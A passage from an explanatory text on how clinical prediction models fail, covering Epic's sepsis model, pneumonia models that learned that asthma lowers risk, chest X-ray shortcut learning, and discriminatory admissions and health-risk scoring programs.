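*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Epic had not used Michigan's records to build the model. The researchers defined sepsis using federal criteria instead of billing codes alone, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

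The model's area under the curve was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Staff were already treating many of the patients whom the model flagged correctly. Of the patients it caught, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. It missed 1,709 others with sepsis, and Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of them still got antibiotics in time. That leaves roughly 680 patients with neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. On these figures, the model flagged only about one in five of the patients whom an alert could have helped most.

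Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's argument that a higher threshold would suit ordinary ward staff, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

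The threshold argument explains some of the false alarms but not the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed, and the threshold used, 6, was within the range Epic recommended. Flagging the 183 patients was a real benefit, but the model flagged 6,971 stays in all, about 38 for each of those patients. The argument about local tuning is stronger, since the study didn't test a version fitted to Michigan's patients.

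Epic also said that its customers' administrators could see the full formula, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. But administrators could not have learned from the weights that the AUC at their own hospital was 0.63. Measuring the AUC required running the model on local patients and checking which of them developed sepsis.

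The study doesn't show whether the model got worse over time or performed this poorly at Michigan from the first day. The hospital, the years and the definition of sepsis differed from those in Epic's tests. The University of Michigan quotes the senior researcher, Karandeep Singh, as accepting that Epic's analysis was correct under Epic's definition.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much the result depends on timing. They calculated the same measures three times for 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, using progressively earlier cut-offs for the scores.

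| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any sign that staff were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than random, probably because the model uses doctors' orders as inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise, and the alert may be accurate but too late to be useful. Some of the drop may also occur because the record contains less information early in a stay. Using doctors' orders also makes the model vulnerable to changes in practice. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics to more patients as a precaution, their scores may rise although they are no sicker.

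### The pandemic

In early 2020, the patients in American hospitals changed within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted sepsis model alerts in four health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), using a score threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. The model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day (9%) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case in each system, and 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) three weeks after it.

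A working model should have flagged a larger share of patients after hospitals cancelled planned operations, because those who remained were sicker on average. This explains some of the increase, but not why the total number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The researchers did not measure how many of the alerts were right. They noted that even correct alerts might have led to the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

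The University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Users were the first to notice the problem, as they were in the two Brigham malfunctions that produced excess alerts.

### A changed code in a learned model

A learned model can also fail when a code changes, as the amiodarone rule did. Yang and colleagues could not obtain Epic's model, so they built replicas from its published list of inputs. Their data covered about 50,000 intensive care patients at a different Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, between 2008 and 2019. They trained the replicas on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years. They also built models using only the inputs of another company, Dascena, which were six vital signs and the patient's age.

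The next table gives the AUC for their neural networks.

| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Vital signs and age | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

In October 2015 the hospital switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to their successor, ICD-10. The network had learned from the old codes for nine long-term illnesses, including diabetes and heart failure. It could not use the new codes, but it still produced a score for every patient. By 2017–2019, its ranking of patients was barely better than random.

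The diagnosis codes had never helped the network much. When the researchers mixed all the years and split the patients at random, which is common practice, the network had an AUC of 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. The random split also hid the problem, because the network was trained on both sets of codes.

These results don't show that Epic's product failed in this way. Its first version was a logistic regression, and the logistic replica declined much less than the neural network, from 0.706 to 0.626. Removing the diagnosis codes barely changed that decline, so the code change explains the neural network's collapse but little or none of the logistic model's decline. The researchers also didn't retrain the models over time, though a hospital might.

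By the last period, staff were also taking fewer microbiology samples early in a patient's stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis had moved from 9 hours to 12 hours. The two changes are connected because the study's definition of sepsis requires an order for a sample, so recorded onset could move later even if patients were falling ill at the same time as before.

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) found that how engineers represent a model's inputs has a large effect on how well the model copes with changes in care. For example, Yang and colleagues list two codes for heart rate, 211 and 220045. Combining them into a single input would help a model in the same way that adding 7099 helped the amiodarone rule, but someone still has to know that the two codes mean the same thing.

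### The revised Epic model

In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, from Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said it began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out. It released that version in August 2022. The new version's sepsis label follows Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of organ damage as well as a suspected infection. The new model is a set of decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can refit it to their own records.

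*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had refitted the new one. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This is strong evidence of an improvement, since both versions scored the same patients.

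The results still varied a lot between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. At the 60% setting, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, so most flagged patients did not have sepsis. The test also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic considers scores unreliable in that situation.

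In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local refitting on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first judged each stay by a single score, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86, close to the 0.90 that Currey and Tarabichi had found in emergency departments in 2025, and about six false alerts for every true one.

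Tuttle and colleagues then judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, so that an early false alarm could hide a later correct one, the AUC fell to 0.53.

The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it may exaggerate the gap between the studies. Wong and colleagues also assessed individual scores with a 12-hour window and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Local refitting may explain part of the difference, and the two teams calculated the figure differently.

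### Finding and repairing each kind of failure

| | Brigham alert rules | Epic Sepsis Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A changed code, a mistaken edit, an upgrade, a fault in another service | Labels that did not match sepsis as the hospital defined it; different patients; possibly changes in care |
| Sign visible to users | None when alerts were missing; obvious when there were too many | Many false alarms; no sign for the patients it missed |
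| Time to discovery | Over three years for amiodarone; days or less for the excess alerts | About three years from release to the Michigan study; weeks in the pandemic |
| Repair | Correct one rule or the service it depends on | Change the threshold, refit the model or replace it; the new version took 18 months |
| Retesting | The corrected rule, and other rules in case the change affected them | The whole model at each hospital, with a new threshold |

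The amiodarone rule took a day to repair once someone had found the fault, because the engineers could correct one condition and leave the rest alone. A refitted model is harder to check because its weights or trees may all have changed. It can therefore do worse on patients the old version handled well, and an alert threshold chosen for the old scores may no longer suit the new ones.

Counting alerts each day is an easy way to monitor both kinds of system. The lead alert lost about 208 alerts a day, so an automatic comparison with the expected number could have exposed the fault within days. It could also have detected the rise during the pandemic. The fault in the amiodarone alert would have been harder to catch because the count stayed the same for a year and then fell gradually. A test patient with a new prescription, backdated by a year, would have revealed that fault as soon as the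 code changed. Wright and colleagues also recommend tools that show which rules depend on a code before anyone changes it.

A learned score can fail completely while the number of stays it flags remains steady. In every 1,000 stays in the 2021 study, the model flagged about 181, of which 22 involved sepsis. If it had flagged 181 stays at random, about 12 would have involved sepsis. To detect such a failure, a hospital has to regularly compare the scores with what later happened to the patients.

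Those comparisons are slower, and the alerts can distort them. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and both orders count towards the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert can help create the label that makes it look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version went live, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four sites had previously used alerts from the old version, so the historical rates may contain the same distortion. Tuttle and colleagues avoided this distortion by using scores that the software had calculated without showing them to staff.

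Hospitals can also monitor the inputs to both rules and learned models without waiting for outcomes. A monthly count of new prescriptions under code 40 would have dropped to zero after November 2009. At Beth Israel Deaconess, the old diagnosis codes would have disappeared from new records after October 2015, probably long before the hospital had seen enough sepsis cases to measure the fall in AUC.

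## Pneumonia and chest X-ray models that learned misleading patterns

Doctors' treatment decisions distorted the sepsis labels, and they can also make a dangerous condition look protective. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University built models to help decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could recover at home. At least two of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but sending them home for that reason could have killed some of them.

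### Predicting who could go home

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each record had 46 facts about the patient, such as age, asthma and blood pressure. The models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital, as about 11% did. The measurements were the most abnormal from the first 48 hours, so a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient would not have had some of them.

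The researchers compared the models by counting deaths among the patients each one predicted would survive. When any of the models predicted survival for about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. The researchers estimated that they would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to reliably tell one of the other models from logistic regression.

One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. For example, a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood was at low risk. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe how they made the method less likely to wrongly label a patient as low risk. When that error counted the same as the opposite one, the program put 98.9% of the test patients in the low-risk group. It classified 90% of all patients correctly, but 422 of those it labelled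 low risk had died. When the error counted 30 times as much as the opposite one, the low-risk group shrank to 34.9% of patients, of whom 15 had died.

Overall accuracy fell to 45%, but the second version was closer to what the doctors wanted, because they had asked for a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. The program put patients in the high-risk group if no rule applied to them. This is a sensible default, since the likely harm from a mistake is an unnecessary hospital stay.

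### Why asthma looked protective

Every patient in the database had been treated in hospital, so the models could learn only how likely a patient was to die with hospital care. To use the models to decide who could go home, the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Both papers state this assumption.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying of pneumonia than other patients. Their explanation is that doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. The models' 46 inputs didn't include intensive care, so the models attributed the better survival to asthma.

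Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 in 100 patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, compared with 11 in 100 other patients. A model that gives patients with asthma a 5% risk matches the records. But if 20 in 100 would die at home, four times as many of them will die if a hospital follows the model and sends them home.

The scanner mark in the earlier invented example stopped being useful at a second hospital. The asthma pattern, however, would hold at any hospital that gives these patients intensive care, so external validation would probably confirm it. The prediction becomes wrong only when doctors act on it and withhold the intensive care that made it true.

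Caruana worked on the 1997 study, but this account appeared almost two decades later. It gives no figures for how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how many died, and the 1997 paper mentions asthma only as an input. The explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. In any case, records of hospital patients can't show that it is safe to send someone with asthma home.

### Why the researchers set the neural network aside

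Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. According to Caruana and colleagues, the networks' AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the 14,199 patients. On another set of pneumonia data, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. The researchers still decided a network was too risky to try on real patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

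Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could fix this by changing its single asthma weight from negative to zero or a positive number. They assumed the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew of ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without the asthma input. They still rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about.

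The researchers could have tested the network for the asthma pattern by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. They could also have changed each of the 46 inputs in turn. But a network can also respond to combinations of inputs, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. A doctor would then have to pick out the few changes in risk that weren't medically reasonable from the many that were.

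The rule learner was easier to check, but its rule sets contained between 90 and 427 rules. The asthma rule was probably easy to spot because it had only one condition and an obviously odd conclusion. A doctor could easily have overlooked a bad rule with four conditions.

Rules can also conflict. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, found that widely used tools still learn rule sets in which two rules give opposite answers for the same case. The Pittsburgh program settled such conflicts by adding up the strengths of the rules on each side. So a doctor who read only the asthma rule couldn't know what the program would predict for a particular patient with asthma, because the opposing rules might have greater combined strength.

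### A model with one curve per variable

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was about as accurate as a neural network but that doctors could still read and correct. They used a *generalised additive model*, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results. For a patient with inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and probability of death $p$, their version is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

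The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk. Each function $f_j$ shows how many points one variable adds or subtracts at each of its values. In logistic regression, every $f_j$ must be a straight line, but here it can bend. The terms $f_{ij}$ cover pairs of variables that interact, such as age and cancer, and a doctor can view each one as a coloured map. The program kept only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which, with the 46 single-variable graphs, gave the model 56 graphs in total.

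A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. The age curve adds 0.35 for a patient aged 86, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else contributes nothing, the total is −0.85, and the patient's predicted risk of death is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.85}} \approx 0.30$$

A doctor can look at each of these numbers separately and object to one of them. The next table compares the readable models with two less readable methods on the same patients.

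| Model | AUC | Can a doctor inspect each part? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 | Hardly |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 0.849 | Hardly |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | Yes |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.857 | Yes |

The differences are small, but on these data using a readable model apparently did not reduce accuracy. The readable model also beat logistic regression by roughly as much as the neural network reportedly did.

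The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the researchers hadn't noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like asthma patients, may get earlier or more intensive care, but they wanted to investigate before changing either graph.

The heart rate graph showed a different problem. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, which meant that it was either normal or not measured. The data contained no rates between 40 and 120, so the curve in that range was not based on any patients. If a doctor had entered a real reading of 80, the heart rate part of the prediction would have had no evidence behind it.

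### What an edit can break

A doctor can repair the asthma graph by flattening it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The model's other graphs stay the same. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so flattening one doesn't change their average score.

But the variables overlap. Patients with asthma often wheeze, and wheezing is a separate input. Another input counts the patient's diseases, including asthma. Suppose the model takes 0.4 points off for asthma and 0.2 off for wheezing, partly because many of the wheezing patients had asthma and received intensive care. If a doctor flattens only the asthma graph, a wheezing patient with asthma still gets a third of the original reduction.

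Deleting the asthma input and retraining could be worse. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated variable can change the remaining graphs. After retraining, the wheezing graph might include more of the effect that the doctor wanted to remove, and there would no longer be an asthma graph where the doctor could notice the problem.

The doctor also has to choose the new value for asthma without data, because the records contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home. The edited graph is in effect an expert-written rule inside a learned model. A correct edit may lower the AUC on the test patients, since they received the same intensive care as the training patients. A hospital that accepted only changes that improved the test score would then reject the correct edit.

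### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Chest X-ray models are harder to check because their inputs are pixels. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve for one pixel, so researchers usually train deep neural networks on the whole image.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied how well networks trained to detect pneumonia worked across three hospital systems. They used 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120, from 30,805 patients, came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They trained networks on images from different groups of hospitals and tested them on images from the same hospitals and from others. They found that the networks could recognise which hospital system an image came from.

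This matters if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another. Suppose 300 of 1,000 X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, but only 20 of 1,000 from hospital B. A network that identifies only the hospital gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. Its AUC on the combined images is 0.76, though it cannot detect pneumonia. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5 because all the scores are the same.

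A combined score can therefore make a network look useful when it can't distinguish between patients in the same hospital. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital is a simple precaution, but it won't reveal shortcuts that work inside a single hospital, such as the scanner mark.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups built models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. If the images of infected patients come from one collection and the images of other patients come from another, any difference between the collections predicts the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation tools to see which parts of the images such detectors relied on, and found confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The detectors had appeared accurate in earlier tests but failed at new hospitals.

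DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result on outside data doesn't prove that a detector uses signs of disease. It may instead rely on patient position, a known shortcut. If most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, such a detector may pass tests at those hospitals but would probably miss an infected patient who was well enough to stand.

### Equal scores and different mistakes

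When several models do equally well on the available tests, those tests can't show which one will work elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. The pictures of stars and moons were a simple case, because several patterns fitted them. Which pattern a network uses may depend on training details that nobody chose with that effect in mind.

The pneumonia study shows that models with similar scores can make mistakes on different patients. Cooper and colleagues compared the mistakes of five models that each predicted survival for about 30% of the test patients, or roughly 1,300 people. Each model was wrong about 13 of them on average. The mistakes involved 31 different patients in total, only one of whom all five models got wrong.

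These models used different methods, and all the patients came from the same database, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would behave in another setting. It does show that a hospital choosing between them by error rate would also be unknowingly choosing which patients to put at risk. To find out what each model had learned, the hospital would need to test it on cases where illness and body position don't match in the usual way, such as X-rays of seriously ill patients standing up and healthy patients lying down.

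### Better data and explanation tools

Collecting more varied data would help with some shortcuts, but the amount of data is usually not the main problem. Cooper and colleagues found that the neural network's error rate had almost stopped improving after about 3,000 training patients. More hospital patients would only have reinforced the asthma pattern.

The researchers needed data on patients treated at home, and they planned to use a second set of records that included some of these patients. Those records would have had their own bias, since doctors mostly send home patients who look well. A trial that randomly sent patients home would avoid this bias, but Cooper and colleagues rejected it as unethical.

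Adding data from more hospitals can also create a shortcut, as in the example with 300 and 20 cases of pneumonia. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) acknowledges that more data doesn't necessarily help and that shortcuts aren't limited to COVID-19 or to certain kinds of network. It recommends less biased data with more accurate labels, and provides software that flags suspicious images for a person to check.

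Some evidence suggests that careful data selection helps avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the data contain that shortcut. The researchers found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. However, the method can find only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought to look for.

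The same caution probably applies to medical foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on many kinds of data and then adapt to particular tasks. The broad training may improve how a model represents lungs, but if developers adapt it using images in which sharpness predicts COVID-19, they still reward it for using sharpness.

Explanation tools can help too. DeGrave and colleagues used them to show that COVID-19 detectors relied on misleading patterns. The tools work best when the pattern is obviously wrong. Anyone can see the problem if a tool highlights a text label in the corner of an X-ray, but a doctor may be reassured if it highlights the lungs, even though the network is responding to the contrast there.

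Some tools explain a model's prediction with a simple rule. Siala and colleagues tested a well-known one, Anchor, and found that two of its rules can apply to the same case but predict different answers. A doctor who trusted one of these rules could be wrong about how the model would treat the next patient.

### Experts' mistakes, and how much reading a model helps

Experts believe false associations too. A specialist who had spent years on a ward where patients with asthma recovered well might have written the same rule from that experience. But a colleague could ask why those patients did well, and the specialist would probably remember the intensive care, whereas the learned rule came without a reason.

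Experts can also make mistakes when they edit a model. A surprising graph may be correct, so a doctor who flattens every surprising graph will remove some real knowledge.

The philosopher Alex London goes further, arguing that doctors already rely on associations they can't explain (described in Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*). They prescribe drugs without fully knowing how the drugs work, because trials have shown that the drugs help. On this view, doctors need to test a model properly but don't need to understand how it works.

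This is a serious objection to insisting on readable models, especially when they are less accurate. On the project's other pneumonia data, choosing logistic regression meant accepting an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86, and ranking patients less accurately can also lead to deaths. Even a model built to be readable can be hard to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' second additive model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the top six for each of three patients.

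Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. That standard would rule out most of today's X-ray networks. It is easier to defend for records with a few dozen variables, where using the additive model did not reduce accuracy.

A trial would also have tested the pneumonia models better than any comparison with old records. Cooper and colleagues suggested giving a model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This would measure what happens when doctors act on the advice.

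But the trial could still have missed the asthma problem. Suppose the doctors with the model treat 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have asthma, and follow its advice to send those 50 home. With the invented death rates used earlier, about 10 of the 50 would die instead of two or three. Total deaths would rise from about 107 to about 115, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers who had seen the asthma graph would know to count the patients with asthma separately, or would correct the model before the trial began.

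## Discrimination in a hand-written admissions program and a learned health-risk score

Records of past decisions can contain discrimination as well as misleading patterns about risk, such as the asthma pattern. A program based on those records can reproduce the discrimination, whether it is written by hand or fitted to data. This happened in a London medical school's screening program around 1980 and in an American health-risk score in the 2010s.

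### A program that copied the admissions panel

St George's Hospital Medical School received about 2,000 applications a year and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants, so most were rejected on the written form alone. About 70% of those interviewed got an offer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, studied how he and his colleagues made their choices and wrote a program to imitate them. He wanted to save time and make the choices more consistent.

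*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reports that Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. Although it was expert-built, Franglen set its weights to match the panel's decisions, much as a fitting procedure adjusts a model's weights to match labels.

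The application form didn't include a question about race, so the program inferred race from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It deducted 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for being a woman.

IEEE Spectrum describes the 90–95% figure as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed, which is different from a correlation. If that is right, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the panel rejected about three-quarters of applicants, and a program that rejected everyone would have agreed with it about 75% of the time.

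Agreement was also the wrong target, because copying the panel's prejudice raised the program's score. Suppose the penalties for race and sex kept 60 of 2,000 applicants from getting an interview, and the panel would have rejected the same 60. Removing the penalties would have lowered agreement by three percentage points, or by six if those 60 had taken the places of 60 applicants the panel would have interviewed. Anyone who judged the program by agreement would have concluded that the fairer version was worse.

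Lowry and Macpherson say the program reflected existing bias and added none. Its close match with the panel makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the program could have been harsher or more lenient than the panel toward minority applicants in the cases where the two disagreed.

### How the penalties came to light

Several people had a chance to stop the program. Collier (2020), one of the two lecturers who eventually reported the school, writes in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that a senior committee reviewed the program and saw nothing wrong. In IEEE Spectrum's version, the reviewers did notice the weights for name and place of birth, but Franglen assured them that these came from earlier admissions data and would make little difference. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, warned his manager that the program discriminated. The manager told him to keep the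 matter confidential, partly so that Joe Collier would not hear of it.

Collier, who had worked on discrimination for years, sent the dean four letters about how the school selected students and got one reply, which didn't address his concerns. In November 1986 he happened to see Evans using the program and asked him to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian. The score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, so the applicant would have got an interview as a Caucasian man but not as a non-Caucasian woman. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties, 15 and three.

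Franglen then came into the room. When Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied, "It used to be worse."

IEEE Spectrum says instead that the lecturers acted after hearing about the internal review. Collier's account is first-hand, but he published it 34 years later.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that could investigate discrimination. In February 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It estimated that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their race or sex. Over the program's four years of use, that would be up to 240 people. The school tried to contact those affected and offered places to three of them. The commission decided against issuing a formal notice. According to a government answer in UK Parliament's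 *St. George's Medical School*, the school accepted the allegations and revised its procedures.

The school's overall figures had looked good because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But those percentages mean little without the share of applicants who had such names, and nobody had collected that figure. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. It also recommended that no single person be responsible for any stage of selection, and that staff who use a selection program find out what it contains.

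### A MYCIN rule with a clause on race

Hand-written rules can carry a record of the reasons for them. In one session with MYCIN, the antibiotic adviser, a user asked how the program used the type of infection. It listed 37 rules by number, and the user chose RULE280, which has seven conditions:

- The patient has meningitis.
- The infection is fungal.
- The stain showed no organism.
- The patient's immune system is not weakened.
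- The patient has been to an area where the fungal disease coccidioidomycosis is common.
- The patient is Black, Asian or Indian.
- A test for *Cryptococcus*, another fungus, was not positive.

If all seven hold, the rule gives evidence of strength 0.5 that *Cryptococcus* is not a cause. The record lists the rule's author as Yu, presumably the Yu who led the 1979 evaluation. The rule's stated justification is that dark-skinned people are more susceptible to meningitis from coccidioidomycosis, and the record cites a 1976 article by Stevens and colleagues on treating that disease with the drug miconazole.

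A critic can use this record to challenge the rule in several ways. The article's title is about a treatment, so the critic can check whether the article supports any claim about race. The justification doesn't mention Indian patients, to whom the rule applies, and it singles out Filipino patients, for whom the rule has no separate category. The justification is also about a different fungus from the one in the conclusion. If coccidioidomycosis is more likely, *Cryptococcus* may well be less likely, but the record gives no reason for setting the strength at 0.5. Race could also be a proxy for something the rule might have named directly, such as how long a patient had spent in the area.

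The critic can then put these objections to Yu, or delete the rule and rerun old cases to see which advice changes. But this record doesn't make the rule right. The justification is for people to read. The engine uses only the conditions and the number, so it would give the same advice if the justification were false or missing.

At St George's, a similar requirement would have forced someone to write down why a non-European name should count 15 points against an applicant. "The panel has always done this" would have been an accurate answer, but also an admission of discrimination.

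### A risk score that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, with a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

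Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. For example, their diabetes and high blood pressure were more severe.

The model used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical cost in the next year. The problem was using cost as the label, because among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients.

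Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, job and childcare demands, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' own prejudices. They don't measure how much each contributed.

An invented example shows how a cost label produces the gap. A hospital has 100 White and 100 Black patients, and the two groups are equally ill. Each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient but $1,600 for a Black patient.

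| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Cost per White patient | Cost per Black patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| 4 | 30 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| 5 | 20 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 6 | 10 | $12,000 | $9,600 |

Suppose a model predicts every patient's cost exactly, and a hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. The hospital selects 60 White patients and 30 Black patients. Among patients with a predicted cost of exactly $8,000, the White patients have four health conditions and the Black patients have five. If the hospital gave the same 90 places to the sickest patients, it would take all 60 people with five or six conditions and half of the 60 people with four. Splitting the last 30 places evenly between White and Black patients would give each group 45 places in total, raising the share of Black patients from 33% to 50%.

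The model in this example makes no errors on its label, so more data or a better fitting procedure wouldn't help. Even if race isn't an input, a model that predicts next year's costs well will reproduce the racial difference, because last year's costs are already lower for Black patients.

### Checking the score against illness

A common test for bias is whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. In symbols,

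$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

where $R$ is the score, $Y$ is the outcome and $E$ is the average. The result depends on what the auditor chooses as $Y$. When $Y$ was cost, the score roughly passed. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. When $Y$ was the number of chronic conditions, it failed. An auditor who had checked the score only against its own label would have found little wrong.

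The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it counts only diagnosed conditions. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap would be larger.

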